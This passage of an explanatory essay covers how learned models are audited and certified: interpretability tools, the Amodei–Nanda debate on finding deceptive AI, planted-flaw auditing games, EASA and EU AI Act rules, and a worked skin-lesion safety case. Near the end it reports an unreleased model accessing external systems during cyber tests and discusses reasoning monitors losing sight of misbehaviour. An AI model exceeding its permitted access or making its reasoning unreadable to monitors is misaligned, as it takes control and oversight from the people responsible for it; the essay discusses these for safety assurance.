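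They also re-examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested a cause, including the answers in Russian. In each case, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved the researchers time, but these cases don't show that it reveals causes a good investigator would miss.

The study tested only tools that read the model's states, because changing those states would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Every behaviour tested also had a cause that editing the prompt could reveal, which may not be true of some important behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure as a bad sign for those harder cases. It does not rule out methods that examine a model's parameters or trace its computations step by step.

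### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubt

Two essays from 2025 disagree about how far this research can go. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers need something like a brain scan for AI models, and set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He thought it unacceptable to deploy very powerful systems that nobody understands, and noted that behavioural tests give only indirect evidence of what a model might do in other situations. Researchers had recently identified millions of interpretable features in a commercial model and traced some of its reasoning step by step. He also pointed to auditing games in which teams had found planted flaws, sometimes using interpretability tools.

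In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers interpretability research worthwhile but doubts that it will ever be reliable enough to depend on alone. The tools are error-prone, and no account of a large network is complete. If researchers find no sign of deception, they can't easily tell whether it is absent or lies in the part they don't understand. Nanda doesn't expect behavioural tests to be reliable enough by themselves either, and recommends combining several imperfect methods that are likely to fail in different ways.

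Amodei and Nanda both want to use internal inspection alongside other methods. Amodei would use it much as a doctor uses a scan to check whether a treatment has worked. They differ mainly in how reliable they expect inspection to become. The evidence from 2026 supports Amodei's view that the tools are getting better at finding planted objectives, since auditors no longer need the training data. It also supports Nanda's doubts about natural behaviour, where three of the leading tools did not help.

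### Why a good search record does not show that nothing is there

One confirmed flaw refutes a claim that a language model is reliable, but to show that the model has no flaws, an auditor would have to rule them out for untested prompts, unsampled tokens and unexamined layers. Auditing games can support the weaker claim that a method finds flaws of a stated kind at a known rate.

If researchers plant 299 different flaws by the same procedure and an auditor finds them all, the auditor can be 95% confident that the method catches at least 99% of flaws planted that way, by the same calculation as for error-free tests. But Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that results can depend heavily even on the training method used to plant a flaw, so the 99% might not apply to flaws planted another way, let alone to flaws that arise by accident.

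The auditor could make the games more realistic by testing whether the method would have found flaws that developers discovered in real models. This would still only test the method on flaws that somebody noticed. A model could also pass every search because it has no flaw on the audited prompts, then develop one in a conversation that is longer or stranger than any in the audit.

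## What do certifiers and regulators accept as evidence?

Certifiers have to approve or reject products before researchers agree on how to find every flaw. They work from rules developed for conventional machines and software, and they are still deciding what role explanations of a learned model should have.

### What fifteen experts expected

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews held between January and March 2024 with 15 people who knew both AI certification and explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops explanation methods. All the participants were from Germany, Austria or Switzerland, or lived there, and the researchers found them through their own professional networks.

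Most of the experts' good experiences came from development, where they had used explanations to find errors in models, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible, and understand their data. Many used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they knew the criticisms and doubted its reliability. Projects failed when the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations, when specialists had no time to study them, or when nobody knew enough to check a correlation that an explanation had revealed.

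The experts disagreed about how much explanations should matter in certification. Some expected them to matter little, because certifiers can set performance thresholds instead and because explanations of complex systems can't be robust or complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification is meant to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds defects should be part of it. But they saw explanations as only a small part of the evidence, alongside testing and formal verification. Almost everyone thought that explainability can't truly be measured, or at least not without user studies.

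Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, but assume that the evidence describes the product correctly. This assumption can be wrong even when the manufacturer is honest, because a heat map can misrepresent the model. Either the manufacturer must guarantee that the explanation is correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible with current methods, or the certifier must learn enough about explanation methods to check how the manufacturer produced it.

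Another expert pointed to the uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that one test case can represent a whole class of similar cases, which makes conventional software easier to test. Suppose a ticket machine charges half fare to anyone under 16. An inspector who reads the code and finds a single comparison with 16 can test the ages 15 and 16 and be fairly sure about the rest. A neural network has no such comparison to read, and two photographs that look alike to a person may get different answers because one has a copyright tag. Explanations could help find the classes a model actually uses, but only if they are faithful.

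Fresz and colleagues believe more interviews would not have changed their findings, because opinions had converged. But the 15 interviewees came from the same professional networks and may share opinions for that reason, so their agreement is weak evidence of what certifiers in general think. The interviews also took place before researchers could turn a language model's internal states into text.

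At least one standard gives explanations a larger role. ISO 21448, which covers the safety of road vehicles, recommends analysing how a learned model reaches its decisions, to show that they depend on relevant data and not on artefacts. According to Fresz and colleagues, engineers can use this analysis as a pass/fail criterion. As with other audits, a pass is weaker evidence than a fail. A newer technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), covers how to evaluate explanations and what role they play in verification as a whole.

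### Aviation starts with the operating domain

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper describing what it expects from machine learning. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in certification projects.

An applicant first describes the operational domain of the whole system, then a more detailed operational design domain for the part that contains the model. For a camera that helps pilots to land, this might list runway types, approach angles and visibility. Engineers use the description to choose training and test data and to decide what to monitor in flight. EASA wants it to cover the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. If fog became 200 times as common, that would count as a departure even if the fog was always within the permitted range.

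Writing such a description is hard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, criticises the agency for giving limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for the model and its data.

The main evidence of reliability comes from what EASA calls learning assurance. The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs as required, generalises well enough to unseen data and is robust.

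EASA gives explanations a supporting role. It says learning assurance has to come first, because explainability is impractical without confidence in the model's performance. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detailed explanations, while pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations they can use as they work. For the first group, EASA wants explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias, and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. It mentions heat maps only as an example of a possible method.

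The absence of unintended behaviour is the hardest of these aims to support with explanations, because heat maps that show no problem don't rule out a hidden shortcut.

EASA also uses "explainability" more broadly than most researchers do. Its explainability objectives include indicating how confident the model is, monitoring whether inputs and outputs stay within their limits, and recording data for investigators. An applicant could meet all of these without knowing how the model reaches its outputs. These measures are useful for certification because they apply to every new input, whereas an audit examines a sample.

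Approval does not automatically extend to a new place. If an operator wants to use an approved function at a different airport, EASA expects the applicant to examine how the domain differs, collect suitable data, and recheck the model's generalisation and robustness. The applicant also has to revisit the explanation methods, but not the list of people who need explanations.

EASA also limits the consequences of a mistake by restricting which components can use machine learning. Aviation assigns each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will initially reject supervised learning at levels A and B, and will accept unsupervised learning only at level D. Its reasons are that there is little operating experience and that nobody has yet settled how an applicant could show compliance with some demanding objectives.

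Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a new issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA still separates assurance, which must show that a system works safely in its declared domain, from explainability, which gives people the information they need to understand the system.

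The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association considers black-box systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Such a rule would exclude even some models that perform well in extensive tests.

### Transparency and reliability are separate duties in EU law

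The EU's AI Act also treats explanation and reliability separately. It applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles are directly relevant to explanation-based audits.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The required explanation is mainly documentation. The instructions for use must describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

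Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard that output or stop the system. An explanation can help them do this, but a person who trusts a misleading heat map may oversee the system less well than someone with no heat map.

Article 15 requires a system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. Providers must state its accuracy in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings. The article sets no numerical limit on error and does not make an explanation proof of compliance. A provider could submit an explanation-based audit as supporting evidence, but would still have to show that the system is accurate and robust.

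The Act leaves much of the meaning of "appropriate" and "sufficiently transparent" to technical standards. The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed wanted definite requirements, such as specific metrics, because without them companies can't tell whether they comply. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so an outside certifier may never examine the explanation.

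These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Medical regulators similarly put more weight on tests than on explanations. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices. They ask developers to use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test data independent, test devices under clinically relevant conditions, and monitor them in use. They mention the interpretability of a model's outputs when discussing how well the doctor and the device work together. The regulators therefore treat explanations as support for the doctor and rely on tests for evidence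 of reliability.

### A safety case for a skin-lesion classifier

None of these regimes rules out explanation-based audits. One way to combine such audits with other evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that safety-critical industries have used historically, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case links each claim to its evidence, so a reviewer can see which claims would lose support if a piece of evidence turned out to be wrong.

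A hypothetical classifier alerts dermatologists to possible melanomas in photographs of skin lesions. The developer claims that it misses at most 5% of melanomas in its stated domain. That domain covers adults at dermatology clinics in one country, photographed with one of three listed cameras, and excludes lesions under the nails. A full safety case would also limit false alarms and explain why 5% is acceptable. The table shows how the evidence relates to the four premises of the audit argument. All the numbers in this example are invented.

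| Item | Evidence | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stated domain | List of patients, clinics, cameras and exclusions | None directly, but it defines where persistence and validity must hold |
| Edited photographs | Tests of whether suspected cues change the answer | Faithfulness, and persistence for those cues |
| Planted flaws | Share of deliberately flawed models that the auditors reject | Judgement |
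| Medical review | Comparison of the model's features with known signs of melanoma | Judgement and validity |
| Tests at new clinics | Melanomas missed at clinics that supplied no training data | Persistence and validity together |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Share of unfamiliar photographs sent to a doctor | Persistence, by withholding cases where it may fail |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Missed melanomas and changes in the inputs during use | Validity and persistence over time |

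The audit begins with heat maps, sorted into groups. Suppose the heat maps suggest that coloured patches beside a lesion affect the model's answer, as they might after training on the ISIC collection. The developer retrains the model on images without the patches, then pastes patches into photographs of 299 randomly chosen melanomas. If the model's answer never changes, the developer can be 95% confident that patches like these change it for at most 1% of melanomas in the domain. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the heat maps were faithful, but it covers only coloured patches.

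To test the auditors' judgement, the developer trains 40 models with various planted flaws and mixes them with sound ones. If the auditors reject 34 of the flawed models, their catch rate for those kinds of flaw is 85%. Dermatologists then check whether the model being audited relies on recognised signs of melanoma, such as an irregular border. If it does, there is a medical reason to expect its rule to work at other clinics, because the disease does not change between clinics. The reason is weaker for patients whose skin tone is rare in the data, since melanoma can look different on dark skin.

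For the tests at new sites, the developer chooses 30 clinics at random and collects ten confirmed melanomas from each. If the classifier misses eight of the 300, its observed miss rate is 2.7%, and the 95% upper confidence limit is about 4.8%. This calculation treats the cases as independent, but patients at the same clinic share cameras and staff, so the real uncertainty is larger. The developer may therefore need more clinics to support the 5% claim.

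Even then, the result would apply to the clinics as a group. A clinic where the classifier found all ten melanomas could still have a true miss rate of up to 26%. If the claim had to hold at each clinic, the developer would need at least 59 melanomas from each, with no misses.

These tests provide most of the evidence about how reliable the model will be in clinics like those in the sample. The explanation evidence matters more where the tests include few relevant cases. If none of the new clinics used coloured patches, for example, only the edited photographs would show how the model responds to the patches.

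The next item covers photographs that the tests did not represent. Suppose clinics start to photograph 20% of melanomas with an unlisted camera, and the classifier misses 30% of those. The overall miss rate rises to 8.2%. If a detector recognises 80% of the unfamiliar pictures and sends them to a doctor without the classifier's advice, the miss rate among the remaining melanomas is 4.0%. If the detector recognises only half of them, the rate is 5.7%, which is above the limit. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how well the detector works, which the developer can measure only on the unfamiliar cameras it has.

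### When should approval end?

A safety case written before approval can't cover unforeseen changes, so it should state what would end the approval. EASA expects applicants to record enough data to detect unexpected behaviour and gradual changes in the inputs. Operators use the records to check that they are using the system safely, applicants use them to compare its performance with their original assumptions, and investigators use them to reconstruct accidents.

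For the skin-lesion classifier, the most important figure is the share of melanomas it misses, which is also the hardest to obtain. Doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so a missed melanoma may not come to light for months or years. To estimate this share, the clinics would have to re-examine a random sample of the lesions classified as harmless, or follow patients through cancer registries.

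The developer could agree to suspend the classifier if it misses 15 or more of any 300 consecutive melanomas. If the true miss rate stays at 2.7%, a given set of 300 has about a 2% chance of triggering a suspension by accident. If the rate rises to 8%, the chance of suspension is about 98%. But at 25 confirmed melanomas a month, it takes a year to collect 300.

A faster trigger can use the inputs, which are available immediately. The clinics might suspend the classifier if the share of photographs that the detector flags as unfamiliar rises from 1% to 5% within a week. This would catch a new camera, but it would miss a change in the disease or its treatment that made the model's rule invalid while leaving the photographs looking the same. Only the slower check of outcomes could detect such a change.

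An update to the model should also suspend the approval until the developer repeats the affected tests and the audit, even if the test score has not changed. The safety case should name the person who can switch the classifier off and describe how the clinics will work without it, because a condition for withdrawal is useless if the clinics can't stop using the classifier.

### Frontier models and the decision to keep training

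Feakins and colleagues note that the debate about safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, is at an early stage. Their developers have to make safety decisions before a product exists. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. The company tightened network access, permissions and the isolated environments in which its models run (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). Controls like these limit what a model can reach, so they can reduce harm even if nobody understands its reasoning.

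OpenAI has since called for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the company wants to work with the US Congress on these requirements and will continue to support state legislation until Congress acts.

If regulators required a safety case before a developer could continue training, the case would have to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, as well as the new inputs that a certificate for a finished model has to cover. An audit of the current model's reasoning would be evidence only about that model, because further training can change both what the model does and how much of that appears in its chain of thought.

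The developer could divide the training run into stages and repeat the audit after each one. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches 90% of planted misbehaviour after the first stage and 70% after the second. The developer would have grounds to stop if it had set a higher minimum beforehand. A steady 90% would be weaker grounds to continue, because the next stage might make the reasoning harder to read. The safety case would therefore also need controls that keep working during that stage if the monitor fails.
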